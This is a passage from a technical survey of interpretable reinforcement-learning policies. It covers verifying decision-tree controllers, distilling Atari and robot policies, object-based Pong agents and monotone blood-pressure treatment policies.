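These proofs cover the state only once per time step. A drone could be inside its safety corridor at every step and still leave it briefly between steps. *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time* (Schilling, Lukina and colleagues, 2023) presents the first method that covers the time between decisions for systems controlled by a decision tree.

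Their algorithm computes a region that contains every state the system can pass through before the next decision, and a second region for the moment of that decision. It splits the second region according to the tree's tests and repeats the calculation for each piece. If a round adds no states to the regions already covered, the proof can hold for unlimited time. They used the method to verify trees for several standard control problems and for a quadrotor drone that has to follow a path.

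They also proved that no algorithm can answer every such safety question over unlimited time, even with the simplest possible equations of motion. For a limited number of steps, the problem is PSPACE-complete. So a tree that is easy to read can still be hard to verify.

### Whether trees are easier to check than networks

The advantage of a tree is clearest for questions about a single decision, such as how far a state can change before the action changes. With a tree, we can calculate the distance to each leaf that has a different action and take the smallest, so the work grows in proportion to the number of leaves. In many networks, each unit either passes on a signal or outputs zero, so a network with 600 such units has up to 2⁶⁰⁰ combinations of active and inactive units to check, although many can't occur and a good solver can skip many others.

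Bastani and colleagues compared how long it took to verify a tree and a network at five states of Atari Pong. The tree, which had 384 tests, took just under 2.9 seconds per state. The network was checked with Reluplex, a leading verification tool at the time, which took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds for four of the states and hadn't finished the fifth after an hour. Reluplex also gave less precise answers. This comparison dates from 2018, and Schilling and colleagues mention many newer tools for networks, so the gap may be smaller now.

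Trees can be harder to verify than networks over many steps. A verification program may follow a whole region of states together, which is easier with a network because it usually gives similar outputs for similar states. A tree can take opposite actions on the two sides of a cut-off, so the region breaks into pieces that move apart. Schilling and colleagues give this as a reason why verification tools made for networks don't work for their problem.

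*Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction* extends a method for verifying neural network policies to policies that combine many decision trees. A person would have to combine the results of all the trees to work out one action, but specialised software can still check whether the policy is safe.

### No proof of success without a model

Bastani and colleagues proved that a decision tree with 15 tests plays toy Pong perfectly forever, but their safety proof for a one-test CartPole tree covered only a fifth of a second. Toy Pong is easier to verify because the ball moves in straight lines and has to return to the upper half of the screen for the game to continue. CartPole's exact equations are nonlinear, and the pole tends to fall unless the agent keeps correcting it.

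For Atari Pong, they couldn't even pose the question, because they had no equations for how the game responds to each action. They could only measure how much the state could change without changing the tree's action. That distance ranged from 0.5 to 2.8 at the five states they tested. A small measurement error therefore wouldn't change the tree's decision at those states, but the decision could still be a bad one.

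Whether people can check a policy depends on the problem as well as the policy, because the tree gives only the action in each state, and checking it also requires a model of how the cart and pole respond. A proof applies only to that model. If a real cart has more friction or a heavier pole than the equations assume, the proof doesn't guarantee that the tree will balance the pole, although engineers can sometimes allow for a range of values in the model.

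### Whether people find trees easier to use

Most of this research measures readability by counting tests or leaves. Silva, Killian and colleagues (2019) studied readers directly in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, the preprint of the 2020 paper on soft trees from the last section. They compared a decision tree, a list of rules and a neural network as aids for human decisions. People rated the tree and the rule list as more helpful than the network and were more efficient when using them (p < 0.001 for both differences).

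These results support the common view that people can follow a tree more easily than a network. But a p-value doesn't measure how large a difference is. Following a policy correctly is also a different skill from noticing that one of its actions is wrong, because someone can work through a faulty tree quickly and accurately and reach the wrong action without noticing.

Ringer and Tokic write that human-subject studies have consistently found trees more interpretable than neural policies. They cite two works for this, a position paper and Lipton's essay, which argues that trees aren't inherently interpretable. They didn't run a user study, and they acknowledge that the number of leaves may be a poor guide to how well people understand a tree.

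In the toy Pong repair, people did find a fault by reading a tree. The tree had only 15 tests, so they could locate the bad action and correct it by adding one more. But they knew where to look because the solver had already found a starting position from which the paddle could miss the ball.

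## Simulated robots and Atari games, where the state variables multiply

CartPole has four state variables, and a decision tree can balance the pole by testing only two. Simulated walking robots have from eight to several hundred state variables, and an agent that plays an Atari game usually receives tens of thousands of pixel values. A policy for such a task can be unreadable because it is too long, or because nobody knows what the numbers in its tests mean.

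### Scoring policies by running time and size

In their 2025 study of distilled programs, Kohler and colleagues tested how readable policies can be across 16 tasks. Eight were classic control tasks, such as CartPole and LunarLander, four were robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo, and four were Atari games. For each task, they started with neural networks that other people had trained, then distilled them into 15 types of small policy: a linear rule, trees of five sizes, oblique trees of five sizes, and very small neural networks of four sizes. Repeating this with different copying methods and amounts of data produced about 40,000 policies.

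User studies of that many policies would be impossible, so the time a computer needs to compute one action stands in for the effort of following a decision by hand, and the policy's size in bytes stands in for the effort of reading all of it.

These measurements mean little if the policies are stored in different ways. A standard software library may compute a linear rule with one operation on a whole array, but evaluate a tree test by test. Kohler and colleagues therefore rewrote every policy as plain Python that runs one operation at a time, like the three MountainCar scores printed earlier. Before that, policies of the same type scored almost the same, even if one had many more parameters than another. Afterwards, the larger ones scored as harder to read.

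Policies of similar length can take very different numbers of steps per decision. HalfCheetah, a two-legged robot that runs in a vertical plane, has 17 state variables and 6 motors. A linear policy multiplies each variable by a coefficient for each motor, so every decision takes 102 multiplications. A balanced tree with 127 tests is about as long, but each decision takes only 7 of them.

Earlier user studies had found trees easier to understand than equations, and the running times are consistent with this. Measured by size, a small network sometimes scores better than a tree, as Lipton would expect. For small networks, both measures also correlated with the time a program needed to verify them.

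Run time is still an imperfect proxy for how hard a policy is for a person to read. A processor multiplies two decimals about as fast as it compares them, while most people find the comparison far easier. A test on the height of a ball also takes as long to run as a test on "feature 12", so these scores measure the length of a policy but not how clear its variables are to a reader.

### Pong and HalfCheetah, but not Seaquest

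For each task, Kohler and colleagues set a score above which they counted the task as solved. These are some of the tasks:

| Task | State variables | Actions or motors | Score that counts as solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 4 | 2 | 490 |
| LunarLander | 8 | 4 | 200 |
| Hopper (one-legged robot) | 11 | 3 | 2,000 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 6 | 3,000 |
| Pong | 20 | 6 | 14 |
| Seaquest | 180 | 18 | 2,000 |
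| Space Invaders | 188 | 6 | 680 |
| Breakout | 452 | 4 | 30 |

Some relatively readable policies solved Pong and HalfCheetah, but none of the small policies solved Seaquest, a game in which the player steers a submarine, shoots sharks and rescues divers.

No type of policy was best for every task. A small network gave the best combination of score and readability in LunarLander, and a tree did in Pong. Simpler policies didn't always score lower. In LunarLander, policies could be simplified up to a point without lowering the score, and in Pong only sufficiently simple policies solved the game. Kohler and colleagues suggest that simplicity can prevent overfitting, as it does in ordinary prediction. The larger policies may also have needed more examples than they were given to copy.

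To find out which tasks have readable policies, the researchers trained a statistical model to predict a policy's running time and size from facts about the task. The number of state variables accounted for 81% of the model's predictive power for running time and 36% for size, more than any other fact. For size, the next most important was how far the original network's score exceeded the score at which the task counts as solved, at 17%.

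The 81% partly reflects how the policies are built. A linear policy needs 180 × 18 = 3,240 multiplications per decision for Seaquest and 6 for MountainCar, however well it plays. Trees don't have this problem because they can ignore variables. Breakout has the most state variables of all, but a person playing it mostly watches the ball and the paddle.

The choice of tasks also makes the cause hard to identify. Only three of the 16 tasks have more than 24 state variables, and all three are Atari games. If Atari games are hard for small policies for some other reason, such as their many kinds of objects, that difficulty would still appear in the model as an effect of the number of variables.

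The Atari results rest on little data. Only about 400 of the policies, or 1%, were for Atari, compared with about 35,000 for classic control and 5,000 for robots. Kohler and colleagues ran each of two copying methods five times per game, compared with 50 times per setting in classic control.

The standard for "solved" is also flexible. An Atari game counts as solved when the policy matches the original network or a human player, whichever scored lower. For the robots, Kohler and colleagues used their own judgment to lower some of the usual thresholds. They lowered Hopper's from 3,800 to 2,000 because one of the trained networks reached only 2,200. HalfCheetah's threshold of 3,000 is about a quarter of what a good network scored in 2018.

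Finally, every policy in the study was copied from a neural network. On average, the copies performed as well as their networks in classic control but much worse on robots and Atari games. The failure on Seaquest therefore shows that these copying methods found no good small policy, but one may still exist. Kohler and colleagues note that their measurements would work equally well for policies trained directly, for example by random search.

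### Linear policies for walking robots

Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, had already trained linear policies for MuJoCo robots without copying anything. Most researchers were using neural networks for these tasks, although Rajeswaran and colleagues had shown that linear policies could compete. Mania and colleagues used an even simpler training method:

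1. Start with a table of coefficients that are all zero, one for each pair of state variable and motor.
2. Draw a table of random numbers of the same shape.
3. Run one episode with a small multiple of the random table added to the coefficients, and another with it subtracted.
4. Move the coefficients towards whichever version earned more, in proportion to the difference.

In practice, each update combines many random tables. If M is the table of coefficients, δ a random table, and r₊ and r₋ the rewards from the two episodes, the update is

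M ← M + α/(bσ) × Σ (r₊ − r₋) δ

where α sets the step size and the sum runs over the b tables whose better episode earned the most. Dividing by σ, the standard deviation of the rewards, keeps the steps from growing too large. Late in training, a small change can make a robot fall early, so the rewards vary far more than at the start.

The method also rescales each state variable using the average and spread of its values so far. Without rescaling, if one variable ranged from 90 to 100 and another from −1 to 1, the same change in a coefficient would affect the motor far more through the first variable than through the second. Mania and colleagues couldn't train the Humanoid, a robot with a torso, arms and legs, without this step. The finished policy is still linear, because rescaling only changes the coefficients and adds a constant for each motor.

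They compared their results with published scores for SAC, a leading method for training neural networks at the time:

| Robot | Simulator steps | Linear policy | Network trained with SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2 million | 3,306 | About 3,000 |
| Walker2d (two legs) | 5 million | 4,205 | About 3,500 |
| Ant (four legs) | 10 million | 2,072 | About 2,500 |
| HalfCheetah | 10 million | 5,024 | About 11,500 |

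The linear policies scored higher than SAC on two robots, slightly lower on a third and less than half as high on HalfCheetah. Some linear policies for the Humanoid averaged a reward of more than 11,500, the highest reported until then. The comparison with SAC is rough, because the linear scores are averages over three training runs and Mania and colleagues read the SAC scores off published graphs.

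Even so, the HalfCheetah score is well above the 3,000 that Kohler and colleagues required, although the two studies may have used different versions of the simulator. A linear policy trained directly can therefore probably solve that task by their standard.

Whether training succeeded depended heavily on the random seed. Across 100 seeds, it succeeded about 70% of the time on most robots but only 20% on Walker2d. Some of the Humanoid policies hopped on one leg, walked backwards or moved in a swirling motion.

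The rewards also encouraged policies that stood still. The Humanoid earns 5 points for every step it stays upright, so it gets almost 5,000 for standing still for 1,000 steps. The search tended to get stuck on these policies, so Mania and colleagues removed the bonus during training and restored it for the final scores.

Recht (2018), in *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning*, concluded that the benchmarks seem to reward exploiting the simulator's approximations more than learning a reasonable way to walk. If he is right, the success of linear policies may partly reflect easy benchmarks, and a real robot might need a more complicated policy.

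*Adversarial Imitation Learning via Random Search* (2020) also reported mixed results. Its linear policies, trained to imitate demonstrations, performed reasonably well on several MuJoCo robots, but on Ant and Humanoid the method could not compete with neural networks within a reasonable training time.

### Whether anyone can read 102 coefficients

The linear policy for HalfCheetah fits on half a page as a table with 17 rows and 6 columns. The rows stand for physical quantities, including the height and tilt of the body, the angles of six joints, and the speeds at which all of these change. A reader can describe the effect of a single number in the table, for example "the faster the rear shin swings forward, the harder the front thigh pushes back".

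At five seconds per multiplication, a person following the policy by hand would need eight and a half minutes for each decision and almost six days without a break for an episode of 1,000 steps. Each decision for the Humanoid would take longer, because its 376 state variables and 17 motors make 6,392 coefficients.

Individual coefficients are also less informative than they look. Their sizes depend on the units, so a reader has to rescale them before comparing the coefficient of an angle with that of a speed. More importantly, the variables change together when the robot runs. A coefficient describes what happens when one variable, such as the speed of the rear shin, changes while the other 16 stay fixed, which rarely occurs.

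The coefficients don't describe a gait either. Running results from thousands of small pushes, and each push changes the state that determines the next. A person has to watch the robot to learn that a Humanoid policy hops on one leg. In stock control or a maze, a reader can often trace where a policy leads, but a running robot's motion is very hard to work out on paper because its feet repeatedly hit the ground and lift off.

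These policies also have no proof that they are optimal, unlike the linear-quadratic regulator. Setting most coefficients to zero might make the policies easier to read, since a motor that responds to three variables is much easier to understand than one that responds to 17. Kohler and colleagues say they didn't test this.

### From pixels to objects

An Atari agent typically sees the last four frames of the game, each shrunk to 84 × 84 grayscale pixels, for a total of 28,224 numbers. A decision tree could test these numbers, but a test such as "pixel 3,061 is brighter than 87" would mean nothing to a reader. People think about Atari games in terms of balls, paddles and ghosts, so most attempts at readable policies begin by turning the picture into a list of objects.

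*OCAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2023) provides software that can find the objects in more than 40 Atari games, using either the picture or the console's memory. Each object has a category, a position, a size and a colour.

It looks for known colours in known places in the picture. In Pong, for example, the opponent's paddle and score are the same colour, but the paddle is always between the two white lines, so the method can distinguish them by position. It misses objects that blink or are hidden behind others.

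The console has only 128 bytes of memory, which include the positions of the objects. To find them, Delfosse and colleagues tracked the objects with the picture-based method while people and programs played, and looked for bytes that changed with each position. They also altered single bytes to see what changed on the screen. Some games store positions in complicated ways. In Kangaroo, the player's position combines several bytes, some of which hold categories instead of coordinates. Reading the memory is on average 50 times faster than searching the picture, and it keeps track of blinking objects.

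They scored both this method and two neural networks that learn to find objects without labels. The score runs from 0 to 100% and compares each method's objects with those found in the picture, so it falls when a method misses an object or reports one that isn't visible. Averaged over seven games, reading the memory scored 94%, and the networks scored 77% and 31%. In Ms. Pac-Man, the memory method scored slightly below the better network, partly because it correctly reported ghosts that were invisible in that frame.

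In eight Atari games, neural networks that received only the positions of moving objects over two frames played at least as well as networks that received pixels.

OCAtari lists only small things that the agent can interact with as objects, so it leaves out the walls of a maze. That matters little in Pong, where an agent can learn the boundaries from experience. In Ms. Pac-Man, an agent that gets only the object list may have trouble working out where the corridors are.

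Most of the Atari policies covered so far also depend on software that reads the console's memory. A robot with a camera has no equivalent, so a neural network has to find the objects in its images. A person who reads the robot's policy must trust that network without being able to read it.

### Concepts, relations and rules

A policy may still be awkward to express in terms of object positions alone. To return a ball in Pong, the player has to know whether the ball is above or below the paddle. A tree that tests one variable at a time can't compare the two heights directly, so it has to approximate the comparison in steps, as the tree for the following car did with "2 × speed − gap".

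Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, solve this by adding relations between objects. A concept bottleneck is a stage in a model where all information has to pass through quantities that people can name. Their agents, called SCoBots, have several such stages:

1. Extract the objects and their properties, such as the position of the ball.
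2. Apply a fixed list of functions to get relations, such as the vertical distance between the ball and the paddle, or the speed of the ball.
3. Choose an action from these properties and relations.

A small neural network learns to carry out the last stage, and VIPER then distils the network into a decision tree. In one state in Skiing, for example, the tree sends the skier right because the left flag is more than 15 pixels away horizontally.

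Removing the relations noticeably hurt the neural version's performance in only one of nine games, but it hurt the trees' performance in six. A network can compute the distance between two positions internally, while a tree has to build it out of many tests.

Another solution is to allow oblique tests, which use weighted sums of variables. The vertical distance between the ball and the paddle is one height minus the other, so an oblique tree can test it without a special feature. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) distils networks into programs made of such tests on meaningful features. It reports that the programs match the networks' scores and that people can explain and edit them.

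Logic rules suit games with many similar objects. A tree has to name each object separately, as in "if shark 1 is close, shoot; otherwise, if shark 2 is close, shoot". A logic rule can say "if any shark is close and at the submarine's depth, shoot". Its length doesn't depend on the number of sharks, just as the length of the block-clearing rules doesn't depend on the number of blocks. In their paper introducing OCAtari, Delfosse and colleagues cited earlier work in which logic policies were readable and generalised better. However, someone has to supply concepts like "close", and if a necessary concept is missing, no rule can express the right action. Shindo and colleagues addressed this by combining logic policies with neural ones, which makes the policies somewhat less readable.

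Many of Seaquest's 180 state variables describe interchangeable objects, so the number of variables is a poor measure of how many different ideas a player needs.

The SCoBots' trees scored at least about as well as pixel-based networks in all nine games and slightly better in five, including Seaquest, which no small policy could solve in Kohler and colleagues' study. But the two studies used different standards. Kohler and colleagues required at least 2,000 points, whereas the SCoBots only had to match networks trained for 20 million frames. The SCoBots could also use relations, and nothing in the method keeps the trees small. Delfosse and colleagues suggest trying shallower trees in future work.

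The comparison with pixel-based networks is also uneven, because people had removed concepts they considered irrelevant for each game, and in some games the SCoBots received extra rewards during training. Skiing rewards passed gates only at the end of the game, which makes it hard to learn which actions helped. With extra rewards for approaching the flags and going fast, the SCoBots reached human scores. The pixel-based networks and the SCoBots without these rewards did worse than random play, so the rewards probably explain most of the difference.

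Imperfect vision seems less of a problem. Delfosse and colleagues made the extractor miss 5% of objects and added random errors of about three pixels to the positions. Their neural agents, which also used objects and relations, learned comparable policies in every game except Kangaroo. Mazes are still a limitation, for which Delfosse and colleagues suggest adding a path-finding method. This would give the policy a feature such as "distance to the nearest pellet along the corridors".

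### The Pong agent that watched its opponent

Readable inputs were most clearly useful in Pong. Delfosse and colleagues read how a SCoBot's tree chose its moves and found that it compared the heights of its own paddle and its opponent's, and largely ignored the ball.

An agent can line up with the opponent's paddle instead of the ball because the game moves that paddle to follow the ball, with a small delay. The correlation between their heights is above 99%. The paddle may even be the more reliable guide, because the ball flickers on the screen.

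To test this explanation, they made the opponent invisible but left it in play. The agent's score fell to the level of random play, as did the scores of pixel-based networks, including some trained with a different method. These networks had evidently learned the same shortcut, although nobody could see it in their weights.

Importance maps, a popular technique for explaining networks, had failed to reveal the problem. They highlight the parts of the picture that influence the network's choice. Here they highlighted both paddles and the ball, which suggested sensible play. But the maps don't show how the network uses that information, so a network that relies mainly on the opponent's paddle can produce the same map as one that relies mainly on the ball. The tree's test named both objects and the relation between them, so a reader could see what was wrong.

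The concepts had names, so Delfosse and colleagues could fix the problem simply by deleting the opponent from the list of objects. The resulting agents could play both the original game and the version with the invisible opponent by returning steep shots that the opponent has trouble catching.

The agent needed no repair by the usual measure, return in the original game, because the shortcut earns high scores as long as the opponent stays visible and keeps following the ball. The shortcut matters only if the game might change or if someone intends to use the agent elsewhere. People who read the tree had a reason to suspect such a weakness, and the experiment with the invisible opponent confirmed it.

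The Pong policies of Kohler and colleagues may use the same shortcut. They copied these policies from networks trained with DQN, and the performance of the DQN networks that Delfosse and colleagues tested also collapsed when the opponent disappeared. A reader could learn whether a tree follows the ball or the other paddle by reading its tests, but not from a score above 14.

In Kangaroo, the fault was in the reward. The mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue her joey, but punching monkeys on the ground floor earns more points, so agents stay there and punch. Anyone watching the game could have noticed this without reading the policy. Delfosse and colleagues added a reward based on the distance to the joey, and their agents then completed the level. The named objects helped because that distance was already available.

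### Trees that test unnamed features

Naming the objects takes work for every game, so another group of methods lets a neural network choose the features. SILVER, which Li, Siddique and Cao introduced in 2025, explains trained networks for simple tasks such as CartPole and MountainCar. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian and Zhao, 2026) extends it to two Atari games, Ms. Pac-Man and RoadRunner, using a network to compress the four frames into 16 numbers.

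The method then uses Shapley values to measure how much each of the 16 features contributes to the network's choice of action. A feature's Shapley value is the change in the network's output when that feature becomes known, averaged over every order in which the features could become known.

Next, the program groups game states with similar Shapley values, making as many groups as there are actions. For each pair of groups, it picks the state closest to the border between them and labels it with the network's action. This gives 36 labelled states for Ms. Pac-Man, which has 9 actions, and 153 for RoadRunner, which has 18. A decision tree fitted to these few examples serves as the explanation of the policy.

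In one state of Ms. Pac-Man, the tree reaches its decision like this:

- Feature 12 is at most 14,173.283.
- Feature 4 is at most 2,304.729.
- Feature 2 is at most 6,694.608.
- Therefore, take action 7.

Anyone can follow these three comparisons, but nobody knows what feature 12 represents. It might respond to a nearby ghost, the number of pellets left, or some unnamed mixture of both. A reader therefore can't judge whether the threshold or action 7 makes sense, or notice a mistake like the one in Pong. Qian and Zhao acknowledge that the features lack explicit meaning, and they hope to use vision-language models to find features that have it.

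These trees fail Lipton's requirement that each input have an intuitive meaning. The tree is only the last step of the policy, so a person working out an action from the screen also has to run the network that produces the 16 features. If we rewrote the whole policy as plain code and measured it as Kohler and colleagues do, the network's calculations would take up nearly all the time and space.

The later *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) keeps the 16 unnamed features but fits the tree to every state the network visited in 1,000 episodes instead of to the border cases. The Shapley values now serve only as commentary.

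Qian and colleagues use a language model to explain the trees' decisions in words. In one Ms. Pac-Man state, according to the explanation, the agent chose action 7 because feature 13 was above its threshold and features 7 and 11 were below theirs. The explanation also describes the agent as very certain, since about 99.7% of the training states at that leaf had the same action. The language model has no information about what the features represent, so its explanation only restates the tree.

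The same method gives a much better result in LunarLander, whose eight state variables are physical quantities. On one path through the tree, the lander fires its main engine if its vertical velocity is at most −0.05, its angular velocity is at most 0.02 and its vertical velocity is at most −0.1. So it brakes when it is falling and isn't turning quickly in one direction. A reader can see that the third test makes the first redundant on this path, and can argue about whether −0.1 is the right cut-off.

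Unnamed features come from the whole picture, so they can contain information about the maze in Ms. Pac-Man, which the object lists leave out. The method also doesn't require anyone to write a list of concepts for each game.

### Agreeing with the network and scoring well

Qian and colleagues judge each small policy by its fidelity, the share of states in which it chooses the same action as the network, and by its return. This table shows how much of the original network's return each copy kept. PPO, DQN and A2C are the methods that trained the networks:

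| Game and training method | Tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man, PPO | About 100% | 74.1% | 64.3% |
| Ms. Pac-Man, DQN | About 100% | 87.1% | 41.9% |
| RoadRunner, PPO | 102.7% | 107.0% | About 0% |
| RoadRunner, DQN | 98.9% | 90.5% | About 0% |
| LunarLander, PPO | 81.8% | 99.1% | −258.1% |
| LunarLander, DQN | 45.6% | 198.4% | −1,471.0% |
| LunarLander, A2C | 55.0% | 44.9% | −598.8% |

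Logistic regression here computes a linear score for each action and picks the action with the highest score. Linear regression predicts the action's number and rounds it, which makes little sense because the numbering is arbitrary. If the evidence is split between action 2 and action 12, the prediction is near 7, which may be an unrelated move. That explains why linear regression does so badly in RoadRunner, which has 18 actions.

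The trees kept nearly all of the return in the two Atari games. But those scores are for the full trees, and Qian and colleagues print only the top three levels of each.

The table leaves out A2C for the Atari games because those networks took the same action in every recorded state. In Ms. Pac-Man, the network chose action 8 all 173,506 times, so a tree with a single leaf copies it perfectly. Qian and colleagues rightly treat these matches as uninformative. Scores given as a percentage of the network's return can also be misleading, because a network that plays badly is easy to match, and a copy can score 198% by playing less badly.

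High fidelity doesn't guarantee a high return, as the corridor example in the last section showed. In LunarLander, the tree agreed with the DQN in 78% of states and logistic regression in 73%, but the tree earned only 45.6% of the DQN's return, while logistic regression earned nearly twice as much as the DQN. The contrast was larger in Qian and Zhao's earlier work. In Ms. Pac-Man, a logistic regression agreed with its network 82.9% of the time but scored poorly, while a RoadRunner tree agreed only 54.7% of the time but scored better than its network.

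Return matters more than fidelity to someone using a policy, and Qian and colleagues also treat return as their main measure. Fidelity matters more when the small policy is meant to explain the network instead of replacing it. A tree that disagrees with the network in 45% of states explains that network poorly, however well it plays.

Both papers also tested their trees on people. Qian and Zhao recruited 30 participants with training in reinforcement learning, and Qian and colleagues recruited 50 people. Participants saw states from Ms. Pac-Man along with a decision tree, worked out which action the tree would choose, and rated how much they trusted it. They could do this by comparing numbers with thresholds, without knowing what the features represent, so the studies don't test whether people could predict the agent's behaviour from the screen.

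Another problem with the second study is that its answers probably measure how well people could follow the tree in the earlier paper rather than the new one. Its four questions give values for features 2, 4 and 12, mostly in the thousands, such as 15,111.683 for feature 12. The earlier tree uses those features and that scale. The new tree for Ms. Pac-Man begins by testing whether feature 13 is at most 0.81, and the questions don't give a value for feature 13.

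## Blood-pressure treatment and the measured price of a readable policy

Doctors know what every variable in a blood-pressure policy means, whereas some of the Atari trees use unnamed features. Doctors may still distrust the policy if it does something odd, such as stopping a patient's drugs after a heart attack. In *Interpretable Policies and the Price of Interpretability in Hypertension Treatment Planning* (2024), Garcia, Steimle and colleagues computed the best treatment policies in a model of American adults, then measured how much health people would lose if the policies had to follow an order that doctors find natural. The average loss was 0.00016 years of healthy life per person, or about 80 minutes.

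### A model of ten years of treatment

In the model, a doctor chooses a patient's drugs once a year for ten years. The state includes the patient's age, blood pressure, cholesterol and smoking status, along with one of ten health conditions. Four of these conditions describe death. The other six, from mildest to most severe, are healthy, past heart attack, heart attack this year, past stroke, stroke this year, and a history of both.

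An action is a combination of up to five standard doses from five types of drug. There are 196 permitted combinations, some with several doses of the same type. None mixes ACE inhibitors with angiotensin II receptor blockers (ARBs), because taking both can be harmful.

The reward is measured in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). A year in full health counts as 1, a year after a stroke counts as less, and death counts as 0. Each drug subtracts about 0.002 QALYs per year for side effects, or about 18 hours of healthy life. After the tenth year, the model adds the QALYs the patient can expect over the rest of their life. The discount factor is 0.97.

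The transition probabilities come from a standard heart-risk calculator, pooled trial results and national death statistics. Garcia and colleagues solved a separate MDP for each of 4,590 people in a national health survey, all aged 40 to 60 with no history of heart attack or stroke. With survey weights, these people represent 66.5 million Americans.

### Never treating a sicker patient less

One of the example patients is a 45-year-old non-smoker with stage 1 hypertension (a systolic pressure of 130 to 139 or a diastolic pressure of 80 to 89). In the tenth year, the optimal policy prescribes one ARB if this patient is still healthy but nothing after a heart attack or stroke, which is probably the opposite of what doctors and patients would expect. Garcia and colleagues suggest that treatment is most valuable when it prevents a first heart attack or stroke, and that afterwards the drug's remaining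 benefit is often smaller than its burden.

A monotone policy never treats a sicker patient less. If we number the health states by severity and the treatments by how much they reduce risk, the policy π must satisfy

π(s) ≤ π(s′) whenever s ≤ s′.

Garcia and colleagues require the policy to be monotone and look for the best policy that meets this requirement, rather than looking for conditions that make the optimal policy monotone. They also require that treatment never becomes weaker from one year to the next.

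Ranking all 196 combinations is somewhat artificial, because single drugs differ little in how much they reduce risk. A class-ordered monotone policy needs only a ranking of groups. Let Θ(s) be the class of health state s, and Ψ(a) the class of treatment a. The rule is then

Ψ(π(s)) ≤ Ψ(π(s′)) whenever Θ(s) < Θ(s′).

In the main analysis, a treatment's class is the number of drugs it includes, and the health classes are healthy, heart attack, stroke, and both events. The policy may switch a patient from a beta-blocker to a weaker ACE inhibitor after a stroke, but it can't move a patient from two drugs to one.

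The price of interpretability is again the best return of any policy minus the best return of any permitted policy. Here the return is in discounted QALYs, averaged over the starting states.

### Three health states and three treatments

A small example with invented numbers shows how the two restrictions differ. A doctor makes a single decision, choosing between no drug, drug A and the stronger drug B. Of the patients, 80% are healthy, 10% have had a heart attack and 10% have had a stroke. These are their expected QALYs:

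| Health state | No drug | Drug A | Drug B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 20.00 | 20.03 | 20.05 |
| After a heart attack | 15.00 | 15.02 | 15.04 |
| After a stroke | 12.05 | 12.03 | 12.01 |

The optimal policy gives treatment B to everyone except stroke patients, who get nothing. It averages 18.749 QALYs per patient but isn't monotone. Of the 27 possible policies, 10 are monotone, and the best of these gives treatment B to everyone and averages 18.745 QALYs. Requiring a monotone policy therefore loses 0.004 QALYs per patient, or 400 QALYs per 100,000 patients.

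If we put A and B in one class, "one drug", and keep each health state in its own class, 15 policies are class-ordered. The best one gives A to stroke patients and B to everyone else. It averages 18.747, which halves the loss from requiring a readable policy. These results depend on the mix of patients. If 98% of patients had already had a stroke and the rest were split equally between the other two states, the best monotone policy would treat nobody.

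The class-ordered price can never be higher than the monotone price, as long as each class is an unbroken stretch of the same ranking. Every monotone policy then also obeys the class rule, so the search for the best class-ordered policy includes all the monotone ones. (The strict inequality in the class rule matters here. If states in the same class also had to get treatments from the same class, some monotone policies would break the rule.)

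For the same reason, merging neighbouring classes never raises the price. If all health states are merged into one class and all treatments into another, every policy qualifies and the price is zero, but a reader learns nothing from the rule. A low price is therefore informative only if we also know how strict the rule is.

### Finding the best monotone policy

With S health states and A treatments, the number of monotone policies is the binomial coefficient "S + A − 1 choose A − 1". If S is fixed, this number grows only polynomially as A grows, so a computer can find the best monotone policy in polynomial time by trying them all. Garcia and colleagues don't expect this to remain true if S and A grow together.

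Polynomial time can still be too long in practice. With 6 living conditions and 196 treatments, there are about 85 billion monotone policies for a single year. Garcia and colleagues therefore use a mixed-integer program, as Vos and Verwer did for trees. A yes-or-no unknown x(s, a) is 1 if the policy uses treatment a in state s, and the program includes the constraint

x(s, a) ≤ Σ x(s + 1, a′), summed over all a′ ≥ a.

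If state s gets treatment a, the left side of the constraint is 1, so the next sicker state must get a or a stronger treatment. The class-ordered version applies the same constraint to classes. Garcia and colleagues allowed up to an hour for each person in the survey, which was enough for nearly everyone in the main analysis.

### Twelve days gained, 80 minutes lost

They compared the policies with the 2017 US guidelines, which recommend drugs for stage 1 hypertension only if the patient's ten-year risk is above 10%. For stage 2 hypertension (140/90 or higher), the guidelines recommend treating until blood pressure falls below stage 1. They specify only the number of drugs, so Garcia and colleagues filled in whichever types gave the most QALYs. The results, in QALYs per 100,000 people, were:

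| Blood pressure | Share of people | Optimal policy's gain over guidelines | Monotone policy's gain over guidelines | Monotone price | Class-ordered price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100% | 3,262 | 3,246 | 15.55 | 15.38 |
| Elevated | 18.8% | 5,603 | 5,569 | 33.66 | 33.65 |
| Stage 1 hypertension | 24.8% | 7,392 | 7,373 | 19.01 | 18.89 |
| Stage 2 hypertension | 15.3% | 2,451 | 2,422 | 29.54 | 28.66 |

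The remaining 41% have normal blood pressure, and almost none of them get drugs under any of the policies.

The monotone policy gains about 12 days of healthy life per person over the guidelines, and the optimal policy gains about 80 minutes more. Requiring a monotone policy gives up only 0.5% of the possible gain. Both policies prevent about 305 heart attacks and strokes per 100,000 people over ten years. The monotone and class-ordered policies differ by less than a minute of healthy life per person, which is statistically significant but has no practical importance.

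Garcia and colleagues write that the price generally rises with blood pressure, but in their table it is highest for people with elevated blood pressure, the mildest of the three raised categories.

### Why the price is so low

Everyone in the main analysis starts out healthy, and most people stay healthy for ten years. The monotone rule changes treatment mainly after a heart attack or stroke, so a policy can give these patients clearly suboptimal treatment without lowering the average much.

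The sensitivity analyses support this explanation. They leave out 13 million people because at least one program for them hit the time limit, and the loss from requiring a monotone policy is 18.33 QALYs per 100,000 among the remaining people. Spreading the starting weight evenly over all health conditions and years raises the loss to 129.13, which is seven times as high but still far below the gain over the guidelines.

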